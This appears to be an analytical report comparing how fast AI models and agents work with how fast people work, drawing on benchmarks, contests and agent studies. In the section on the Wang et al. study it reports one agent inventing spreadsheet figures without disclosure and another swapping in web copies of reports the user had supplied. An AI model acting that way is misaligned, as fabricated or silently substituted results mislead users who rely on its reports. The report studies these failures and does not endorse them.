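| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 59 | $10.04 per task | Nov 2026 |
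| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 57 | $6.24 per task | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 139 | 55 | $10.02 per task | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 235 | 36 | $0.41 per task | Nov 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (max) | 81 | 23 | $1.77 per task | Nov 2026 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 428 | 14 | $0.54 per task | Nov 2026 |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | no score | – | Nov 2026 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | no score | – | Nov 2026 |
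| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | – | – | $150 per million output tokens | Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI Codex model on Cerebras | 1,000 (claimed) | – | unclear at launch | Feb 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B on Cerebras | 2,000 | – | – | Oct 2024 |

The fastest models are not the strongest. Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 have no score on the index, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the fastest model with a score, has only 14. Claude Haiku 5.5 is perhaps the best compromise between speed and strength. It is two and a half times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5 but scores much lower. Small or weak models can also be slow. Qwen3.8 27B, a small model that scores 20 at its highest setting, ran at only 42 tokens a second.

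These speeds depend on the service and the date as much as on the model. GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting ran at 54 tokens a second in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard listed it at 79 at the end of October and 67 a few days later. K2 Horizon fell from 681 to 123 over the same few days. vLLM is a free program for running models, and its developers claim that one cloud company used it to serve DeepSeek V3.2 at 230 tokens a second, more than four times the speed of most other providers of that model. They are describing their own product, but a difference this large is plausible because speed depends so much on batch size and the number of chips.

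Artificial Analysis has also changed its definition of output speed. Since 3 November, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, output speed has covered the whole request, including the wait for the first token. The early-November figures above still appear to follow the older definition, which excludes that wait. Neither definition includes the time an agent spends waiting for its tools.

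### What paying for speed buys

Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Willison (2026) reports that it cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal price, with a half-price offer for the first few days. Under Steinhardt's rule, paying six times as much per token could buy 36 times the speed. The gain would be much smaller under Erdil's model. For the five models he studied on H100s, the highest speed at any price was only 1.6 to 2 times the speed he considered economical.

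Some customers may still find this worthwhile. To reproduce the speeds and prices that providers chose in 2024, Erdil had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it is generated. For customers who value speed this much, paying six times the price is worthwhile once tokens arrive about 1.8 times as fast. Erdil inferred the exponent from his own model and didn't survey any buyers, so it is only a rough guide to what people would pay.

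Groq's specialized chips read memory at up to 80 TB a second, about 24 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. According to the cube-root rule, this should make a model 2.9 times as fast. In Erdil's 2024 data, Groq was 2 to 3 times as fast as the best provider using Nvidia chips. But each Groq chip holds only about 230 MB, so Llama 3 70B would need more than 300 of them for its weights alone, even at one byte per weight.

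Cerebras goes further and builds a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, so much less data has to travel between chips. In October 2024 Willison demonstrated Llama 3.1 70B running on Cerebras hardware at 2,000 tokens a second, over eight times the maximum that even Erdil's optimistic formula allows for a model of that size on H100s. Erdil's limit therefore applies to chips linked in the usual way, and a sufficiently different machine can exceed it. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens a second for a new programming model on Cerebras hardware. None of the settings above 50 on the November leaderboard came close to that speed.

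Customers usually care more about when the answer arrives than about tokens per second. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked GPT-6 Luna on its low setting first by time per task, at 0.6 minutes. Luna had run at only 115 tokens a second earlier in the month, less than a tenth of the speed of Celeris-1, but it finishes quickly because it writes little. It scored just 10 on the index. Claude Opus 5.5 on its maximum setting wrote at nearly the same speed as Luna but took more than ten minutes to begin its answer.

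## Do long chains of reasoning use up the speed advantage on hard problems?

Whether a long chain of thought cancels a model's speed advantage depends on how long its tokens take to generate compared with the time a person would need for the same problem. A model that takes ten minutes is faster than a person who needs an hour and a half, but slower than one who needs five minutes. Mathematics, puzzles and programming contests offer the clearest comparisons because both models and people spend most of their time on these tasks reasoning.

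### The break-even length

When a model works in a single chain and calls no tools, its wall-clock time is the number of tokens N divided by the serial speed v. If a person takes T seconds over the same problem, then

> speed ratio = T × v ÷ N

The ratio is 1 when N equals T × v, the break-even length. A longer chain makes the model slower than the person.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students have an average of 90 minutes per problem. At 80 tokens a second, a fairly typical speed for the strongest models of late 2026, the break-even length is

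> 90 × 60 seconds × 80 tokens a second = 432,000 tokens

At 80 tokens a second, a model can write 432,000 tokens in the 90 minutes a student has to find a proof. That is about 324,000 words, or three or four novels. If the model finds the proof in 43,200 tokens, it is ten times as fast as a student who uses the full 90 minutes, and if it needs 4.32 million tokens, it takes ten times as long. At 1,000 tokens a second, it could write 5.4 million tokens before it lost its speed advantage.

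| Time a person needs | Break-even at 80 tokens a second | Break-even at 1,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 800 | 10,000 |
| 5 minutes | 24,000 | 300,000 |
| 90 minutes | 432,000 | 5.4 million |
| 8 hours | 2.3 million | 28.8 million |

A model can reason only briefly on short problems before it becomes slower than a person. If a person needs ten seconds, a model generating 80 tokens a second loses its advantage after about 600 words of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 on its maximum setting takes more than ten minutes to begin its answer. It could be up to nine times as fast as a student on an olympiad problem, but on a problem that takes a person five minutes, it would take at least twice as long.

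Developers now allow chains of reasoning long enough to affect the speed advantage. For attempts at unsolved mathematical problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) sets a budget of one million output tokens, which takes about three and a half hours to write at 80 tokens a second. This calculation slightly underestimates the time for some model designs, in which each token takes longer as the chain grows. When a model makes several attempts in parallel, dividing their total tokens by the speed of one chain overestimates the time, because the elapsed time depends only on the longest chain.

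### Problems that take people longer also take models more tokens

A 2025 study in *PNAS* from Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT found that reasoning models need more tokens for some problems than for others. If they needed the same number for every problem, their speed advantage would grow steadily with difficulty. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, a researcher in the group, gave volunteers and reasoning models the same set of problems, covering seven types. He timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought.

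The problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same was true across types of problem. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the ARC challenge, which requires inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid, was the most demanding. The preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, had already reported the pattern for four types of problem.

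*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the study's correlations between human time and token counts for the model DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between types of problem was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Within a type it averaged 0.57, so human time accounts for roughly a third of the variation in token counts. Token counts are therefore a fairly good guide to which types of problem take people longer, but a much weaker guide to individual problems.

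De Varda chose not to measure the models' running times, because they depend more on the hardware than on the effort a problem requires. This is sensible in a study of difficulty, but a speed ratio needs the model's time as well as the human's. Suppose people solve three problems in 10, 20 and 40 seconds, and a model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, the model is eight times as fast on all three. A model that wrote ten times as many tokens at the same rate would be slower than the people on every problem, yet both models' token counts would correlate perfectly with the human times.

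The correlation also doesn't show whether the advantage shrinks on harder problems. That depends on how steeply the token count rises with human time. If tokens grow in proportion to T^k, the formula above gives

> speed ratio proportional to T^(1 − k)

If k = 1, the ratio is the same for easy and hard problems. When the human time rises a hundredfold, the ratio falls to a tenth of its value if k = 1.5 and rises tenfold if k = 0.5. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of times and token counts within each type, but this correlation can be equally high for all three values of k. One would need the slope of the relationship and the serial speed to learn how the advantage changes with difficulty.

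Critics of the study have mostly disputed whether it shows anything about how models think. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote lengthy reasoning even for "2 + 2" and suspected that token counts reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu and Wang tested two open OpenAI models on six types of problem and found that harder arithmetic produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which is difficult to explain as habit alone. The models' effort setting barely changed the correlations or the token counts on arithmetic.

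Extra tokens take time, whatever the reason a model writes them. A model that writes 100 tokens about "2 + 2" takes 1.25 seconds, and most adults would have answered by then. How closely token counts follow human times also depends on training. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which smaller models learned by copying a reasoning model's output, and the correlation between their token counts and human times was 0.34 instead of 0.64.

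### The mathematical olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Contests are better evidence about speed because they limit people's time and show what an AI achieves in a known time. The IMO has six problems over two sessions.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, people first translated the problems into a formal language. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Three days is 48 times the average of 90 minutes that a student has for each problem, which gives a speed ratio of about 0.02. If "within minutes" meant five minutes, the ratio on the quickest problem was 18, and the ratio would have varied by a factor of about 860 within one exam.

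A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level without tools or the internet. Google's, a version of Gemini, read and answered the problems in ordinary language within the students' time limit. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that both models scored 35 of 42 points. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's breakthrough came from letting the model reason for hours, where earlier models had reasoned for seconds. An hour of writing at 80 tokens a second is 288,000 tokens, so a chain lasting a few hours would exceed the break-even length for a single olympiad problem.

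Both models failed on the sixth problem. At least five students gave a correct proof within the time limit, since five had perfect scores that year.

In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote), announced perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the IMO's organisers graded both models through their official process. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a set deadline, without human help. That deadline may not have matched the students' four and a half hours, so the scores are evidence of the models' ability but can't be used to calculate their speed relative to the students.

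Deedy Das, an investor, also reported perfect scores that year for four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. He ran the test himself and used Claude-based AI agents as graders, so it had no official supervision or shared clock.

### Programming contests under one clock

At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), student teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the same limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions alongside the students'. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest. Google's Gemini solved 10 within five hours. Gemini competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and, as Willison notes, started ten minutes after the students.

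In the optimisation contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, contestants improve a program until time runs out and the best score wins, so the contests compare quality at a fixed time rather than finishing times. AtCoder's 2025 world final lasted ten hours, and OpenAI's model ran throughout without help, under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The model led for much of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho) overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts his final margin at about 9.5%.

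The model might well have won if the contest had ended earlier. This fits the correspondence chess argument that people gain more from extra time than machines do, but the evidence is only one contest between a few people and one model.

AI systems won later contests. Sakana AI reports that its agent beat all 804 human participants in a regular AtCoder optimisation contest, at a computing cost of $1,300. OpenAI's system then easily won the two-day world final of 2026, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that the number was hard to predict. If "a few" means three, people would have needed five days to do what the AI did in two, a speed ratio of 2.5.

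The overnight break may also have helped the AI. Contestants could not submit between 22:00 and 08:00 (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026), but a program can keep working while people sleep.

AtCoder's other final, for problems with exact solutions, gives the most informative times. In an official exhibition match, twelve of the world's best competitive programmers and OpenAI's system had seven hours to solve five problems, labelled A to E. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system had usually solved everything in under an hour in tests on earlier contests, and that it handled A, B and C similarly this time. It failed repeatedly on D before solving it after about three hours, and solved E later. The system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness that let it use more computing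 power during the contest.

No person had solved more than one problem after two hours, so the AI was at least twice as fast on the easier problems. The gap was smaller on D. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. The runner-up scored 4,300 points and no person solved C or E, so the runner-up must have solved A, B and D. The AI was therefore at most 7 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.3 times as fast on D. The real ratio was probably lower, because the runner-up also solved A and B in those seven hours.

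Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that they entered their system in three live rounds on Codeforces, a popular contest website, in March 2026, without official supervision. It finished a two-hour round in 51 minutes, a round of two and a quarter hours in 57 minutes, and a round of two and a half hours in 1 hour 41 minutes. They say it was the first to finish all the problems in each round.

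The slowest result came from the only one of the three rounds also meant for the highest-rated contestants. Running code takes up some of the time, since testing a program once can easily take over a minute.

The developers reported these figures themselves. They competed under ordinary-looking account names on a site that restricts AI-generated content. They submitted each solution from separate accounts as soon as it was ready, then the full set from one account when the human contestants had nearly finished. The reported finishing times may therefore include some deliberate waiting.

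### How far the advantage shrinks

The last column of the table is the time people had divided by the time the AI took. If a person solved the problem within the limit, the true speed ratio is at most this figure. The figure is less informative when nobody solved the problem, because contestants divide their time among several problems.

| Contest | Time people had | AI's time | Limit ÷ AI's time |
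|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024, slowest problem | 90 minutes on average | up to 3 days | as low as 0.02 |
| IMO 2025, five of six problems (Google) | two 4.5-hour sessions | within the limit | at least 1 |
| ICPC 2025, all 12 problems (OpenAI) | 5 hours | within the limit | at least 1 |
| Codeforces Round 1087 | 2 hours | 51 minutes | 2.3 |
| Codeforces Round 1088 | 2.5 hours | 1 hour 41 minutes | 1.5 |
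| Codeforces Round 1089 | 2.25 hours | 57 minutes | 2.4 |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026, problem D | 7 hours | about 3 hours | 2.3 |

Long reasoning doesn't usually make the newest systems slower than people at contest problems they can solve. But near the limit of their ability, the systems seem to be at most two or three times as fast as people, far below the 10 to 100 times in Amodei's forecast. The speed advantage can be much larger on problems that are easy for a model, as it probably was on the 2024 IMO problem solved fastest.

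The difficulty of the problems that models can solve is rising quickly. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the 2026 final that six months earlier they could not have solved most of its problems. If progress continues, models could soon solve a problem like D in minutes, and the problems that take them three hours would be ones that no model can solve today.

Psyho observed that the AI no longer either finds a solution quickly or fails completely. A model that can also succeed after three hours of failed attempts is more capable than one that can only succeed quickly, but its slow successes lower its average speed ratio if that ratio is based on successful runs.

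Most of these systems probably also used much more computing power than an ordinary customer would use for a single chain of reasoning. OpenAI's system needed three hours for problem D with its harness, and someone running the same model once might wait longer or get no answer.

### Open problems have no human time

Some models now think for much longer than any contest allows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures, most from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

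A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures within these limits, one in 15 hours and the other in 16. The other four models solved none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it eventually solved five.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Working time of each success | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
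| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |

The same model's time on problem 74 varied by a factor of nearly four. Attempts ran out of money before they ran out of time. Most successful runs cost around $15 an hour, and at that rate the intended budget of $300 lasts about 20 hours. The harness calculated Astra's spending at a cheaper model's prices, so the 65 attempts in the benchmark run that produced no proof actually cost $545 to $572 each, nearly twice the intended budget. One further attempt in that run disproved problem 1, but it cost $405, so the researchers didn't count it towards the score.

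Failed attempts add a lot of time on harder problems. On problem 571, one of three attempts succeeded. If that is the true success rate and failures also last 41 hours, a proof would take 123 hours on average with attempts made one after another, though three attempts are too few to estimate the rate well. The researchers completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. At least some of these conjectures might never be solved at this budget, however many attempts were made. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the computing cost of all the attempts at over $220,000.

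These hours can't be meaningfully compared with the decades for which the problems stood open. Problem 1 dates from 1931, about 95 years before Astra disproved the conjecture in 27 hours, which gives a ratio of about 31,000. But nobody worked on the problem continuously for 95 years, and for long stretches people had neither the later techniques nor much interest. The benchmark also contains only problems that people had failed to solve, so it can't show how long people take when they succeed.

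A more reasonable comparison is with the time a good mathematician needs for a result of this kind once on the right track. If that were a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, Astra would have been about ten times as fast on problem 126, which took it 16 hours. But the month is an assumption, and Astra produced no proof for most of the 68 conjectures.

Having to use Lean puts the AI at a disadvantage, because a person would normally write the proof in ordinary mathematical language. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite. Astra spent some of its hours translating into Lean. "Working time" may also leave out some waiting, in which case the elapsed time would be longer.

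By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Reports of such results often give the cost but not how long the model spent reasoning. For ten other problems that OpenAI solved in August, Willison (2026) reports a claimed cost of under $2,000 each and notes that the company didn't say how many attempts at other problems had failed. That cost doesn't show how long the model took, because $2,000 could pay for one chain of reasoning that ran for days or for many that ran in parallel for an hour.

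The First Proof project could in principle provide the missing human times. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and the mathematicians have already found short proofs but not published them, so they could say roughly how long each proof took.

How long the AI took is less clear. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James R. Lee describes trying the problems over a weekend on a model still in training. The model solved two at first. As training continued, it solved at least three more by the company's estimate, two of them two days apart. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry. The elapsed time therefore includes training and human advice as well as the model's reasoning.

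## How long do agents take on work that occupies professionals for hours?

Contests often give people and AI systems the same time limit, but professional work rarely has one. Only a few studies compare how long people and AI systems take on the same professional tasks, and their speed ratios range from below 1 to over 300. The ratios differ mostly because some researchers count failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the result, while others don't.

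### Fewer and larger steps

METR finds that agents are "several times faster" than people on the software tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a working program on the first try, while a person writes a draft, runs it and corrects it. Agents also need to look up less, and many write code much faster than software engineers. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's set-up.

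*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an idea of how large this variation can be. It ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the same questions and tasks in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median run took 1.7 times as long in Codex. On the questions, the model wrote about 80 tokens a second in both harnesses but 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex. On three command-line tasks, it took 21 to 51 minutes in Codex and 9 to 13 minutes in Claude Code. The Codex runs also went through a different provider, which may explain part of the gap. A 1.7-fold difference could make a true ratio of 8 look like 5 or 14, but not 1 or 50, so rough times would still be useful if METR described the set-up.

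The best direct measurement comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The researchers chose 16 computer tasks from data analysis, engineering, administrative computation, writing and design, including checking attendance records, matching invoices, preparing a quarterly report and designing a company's web page. For each task they hired three people with relevant jobs through the freelance site Upwork, 48 in total, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source harness OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

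On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The paper's abstract describes this as "88.3% faster", which a reader could take to mean less than twice the speed. An agent that needs only 11.7% of a person's time has a speed ratio of

> 1 ÷ (1 − 0.883) ≈ 8.5

Across all tasks, including those they failed, the agents took 88.6% less time than humans, a ratio of 8.8. The paper's introduction also gives 96.6% as the upper limit on how much faster agents deliver work, which would mean a ratio of 29, but elsewhere in the paper that figure is the reduction in the number of actions.

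The action counts support METR's explanation. Where both succeeded, agents took 96.4% fewer actions than people, or about one for every 28. They were only 8.5 times as fast, so each of their actions must have taken roughly three times as long as a human one. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted, since a person typing a short phrase and an agent writing an entire file each count as one action. But agents also seem to save time by doing more in each step. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, each step took a median of 25 seconds, far longer than a mouse click.

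Agents can do so much in one step because they write programs for nearly everything. In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents wrote programs even to make slides and logos, which people mostly made by hand in design software. A short script can clean thousands of rows in a spreadsheet, while a person using a mouse has to make many separate edits. The advantage should therefore be largest on repetitive work that a program can do and smallest on work that requires looking at images or clicking through unfamiliar software.

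The ratio of 8.5 is an average over quite different kinds of work and rests on only three people per task. For ChatGPT Agent and Manus, the researchers could read the times only to the nearest minute, with an error of up to 60 seconds. On a five-minute run, this could change a ratio of 8.5 to anything from 7 to 11. About a quarter of the recorded human workflows involved AI tools, so the human times do not purely reflect unaided work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates at least are out of date.

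### Speed on work that fails

The agents' speed came with much worse results. On the study's automatic checks, people scored 84.6% and agents 47.3%. If one treats these scores as chances of success and counts failed attempts on both sides, the ratio per correct result is

> 8.8 × 0.473 ÷ 0.846 ≈ 4.9

Even this assumes that repeating a failed task eventually works and that somebody notices each failure immediately. Results varied greatly by type of work. OpenHands with Claude scored 91.7% on the writing tasks, close to the human score of 94.4%. Manus scored 83.3% on writing and 0% on engineering.

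Some agents invented results. One couldn't read the photographed bills whose figures it was supposed to copy into a spreadsheet, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports that a user had supplied, so it searched the web for other copies. Making up a number takes less time than finding the right one, so anyone who trusted that spreadsheet would have recorded a fast success. Invented work probably doesn't explain the study's main result, though, since the time saved was almost the same on successful tasks as on all tasks.

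People also sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three people who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all four agents made a version for laptops only. Human workers also worked on fonts, colours and layout. If an employer wants these extras, the agent's time should include adding them, so a ratio of 8.5 is too high.

Manus failed one data-analysis task because it couldn't find its way through the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. That is about 3.2 times as fast, well below the average speedup.

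### How a ratio of 90 becomes 1.1

OpenAI reported a far larger ratio in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on assignments based on real work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the assignments, which often came with reference files such as spreadsheets, slide decks or design drawings. For 220 of the assignments, other professionals compared the model's work with an expert's without being told which was which.

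Experts needed an average of 404 minutes for each of these assignments. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which implies about 4.5 minutes, and cost 1/474 as much. The researchers call these ratios "naive" because they ignore the quality of the work and the time it takes to check it. The graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in only 39% of comparisons.

The researchers then calculated how long the work would take if an expert reviewed the model's attempt and did the whole assignment over again whenever the attempt wasn't good enough. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a first review, so with GPT-5 the expected time is

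> 4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That lowers the speed ratio from 90 to 1.12. If the expert instead keeps requesting new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is

> (4.5 + 109) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes

and the ratio is 1.39. The cost advantage shrinks in the same way, from 474 to 1.18 or 1.63.

The table shows these ratios for four OpenAI models. Dividing 404 minutes by the naive ratio gives the time per attempt. The free-checking column multiplies the naive ratio by the win rate to show how fast each model would be if it could retry until it won and a perfect verifier judged every attempt instantly.

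| Model | Win rate | Minutes per attempt | Naive ratio | Retries, free checking | One attempt, expert review | Retries, expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 327 | 41 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 186 | 54 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 161 | 57 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 90 | 35 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The better models took longer. GPT-5 won about three times as often as GPT-4o but spent nearly four times as long on each attempt, so the two would be about equally fast if checking the work took no time. When an expert has to review the work, GPT-5 saves the most time even though it is the slowest model, while using GPT-4o would take the expert longer than working alone.

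When an expert reviews the work, making the model faster would help far less than making it more reliable or its work quicker to check. If GPT-5 delivered its work instantly, the ratio for one attempt would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. If it kept its present speed but won every comparison, the ratio would be 3.6.

Nobody timed an expert who worked this way, and the calculation's assumptions are rather unfavorable to the model. An expert would probably improve the instructions after a bad attempt and get faster at reviewing. The calculation also assumes that the expert redoes every assignment on which the model fails to beat the human version. But when Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing work, the most common rating was acceptable but worse than the human's, and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If only that work had to be redone, the expert would redo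 at most 18% of assignments, and the ratio would be about 2.2.

Other omissions have mixed effects. The researchers left out the time someone would spend reviewing a human's work, which makes the model look worse. They also left out the cost of disastrous mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. About 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic. Most office workers also have to find out what a task involves before they start, whereas the models received the full context in their instructions. When the researchers cut some of that context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse.

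The naive ratio is somewhat unreliable because the human times are self-reported. Experts said how long the work had taken them in their jobs, and reviewers checked those figures, but nobody timed the work. The paper also gives a second average for the same 220 assignments, 9.49 hours, which would raise the ratio from 90 to 127. The median is only 5 hours, because a few assignments of up to 100 hours raise the average. The models won most often on assignments of under two hours and less often as the work got longer, so their work was least likely to be good enough on the assignments that contribute most to the ratio.

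### How long current agents run without a time limit

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko provide the best recent data on how long agents work without being told when to stop. They collected 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, covering programming, computer use, web research, document editing and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' limits on time and spending, set each model to its maximum reasoning effort, and ran a timer that the agent could not change.

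The median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. In Codex, the medians were 10 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 80 tokens a second, a model can generate at most 62,400 tokens, or about 47,000 words, in one chain in 13 minutes. Of the 222 tasks, 52 are exam questions, so the median for longer projects is probably higher.

Agents run much longer on some programming work. A preliminary study used ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%. Sol usually stopped after about half an hour, almost regardless of the task, and scored 82.0%. Two earlier models differed by a similar amount in time but by less in score. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes and passed 65.1% of the tests,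 while GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. Each comparison is between different models, so the extra time may not be what improved the scores.

These running times can't be turned into speed ratios, because the researchers didn't measure how long people take on the tasks. The paper's only human times are the models' guesses. In another preliminary study, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take them and how long it would take a skilled professional. Fable's guess for the professional was about four times its guess for itself, and Sol's was about three times.

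The models guessed that they would have a larger speed advantage over people on longer tasks. Neither model predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but both predicted that they would be about ten times as fast on long ones. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable guessed 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a human, or about two years of full-time work. Both models predicted that people would be faster on OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary desktop software.

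The models mostly overestimated their own running times. On the 222 tasks, Sol's forecasts were about three times as long as its actual times, and Fable 5.1's were about 1.3 times as long. Multiplying the models' guessed speed advantages over humans by these factors gives a speed ratio of about 9 for Sol and 5 for Fable. This is close to the 8.5 that Wang and colleagues measured, but the agreement may well be a coincidence. The two factors come from separate experiments and, in Fable's case, from different versions of the model, and the human times are still guesses.

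Such guesses are probably unreliable. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that on 68 mostly short tasks, GPT-5 typically overestimated its own time by a factor of 6 and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly 4. GPT-4o also estimated that multi-step runs lasting ten minutes had taken 30 seconds. Models may be better at guessing human times, since their training data contains many statements about how long things take people, but neither paper compared those guesses with measured times.

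### Whether more time improves the result

A short run is useful only if the agent has done the work properly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents were stopping too early by asking them to work on each task for three different times, the longest usually 16 times the shortest. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The researchers chose these times, so they don't show how long the tasks take people.

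When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable only 1.9 times. But for all three models, asking for the longest working time instead of the shortest raised the score on only 23% to 25% of tasks, left it unchanged on 62% to 64%, and lowered it on the rest.

On many of these tasks, the agent had probably either already succeeded in the shorter run or lacked an ability that more time couldn't supply. It also wasted some of the extra time. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 74 had the agent re-checking earlier work towards the end, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. A long run therefore doesn't show that the task required a long time.

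The extra time occasionally made a large difference. On one task with desktop software, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. A study that timed only the shorter run would have shown that Fable was fast, but the result would have been unusable.

Agents need more steps for longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder version of the desktop test, agents used 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks people find easy and on none of the tasks people find hard. More steps normally take more time, so agents probably take longer on this kind of work when people do.

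### Equal time budgets

Researchers can also give people and agents the same amount of time and compare the quality of their work. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, using seven machine-learning research problems and 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were the total across several separate attempts, of which the best counted, so that figure measures the amount of work rather than elapsed time.

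The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts, but this speed helped them less and less as the hours passed. They were clearly faster at reaching a modest score. The best agent would have needed more than eight hours to match what the experts achieved in eight, if it could match them at all. The same agent could therefore have a speed ratio well above 1 for a modest result and below 1 for a good one.

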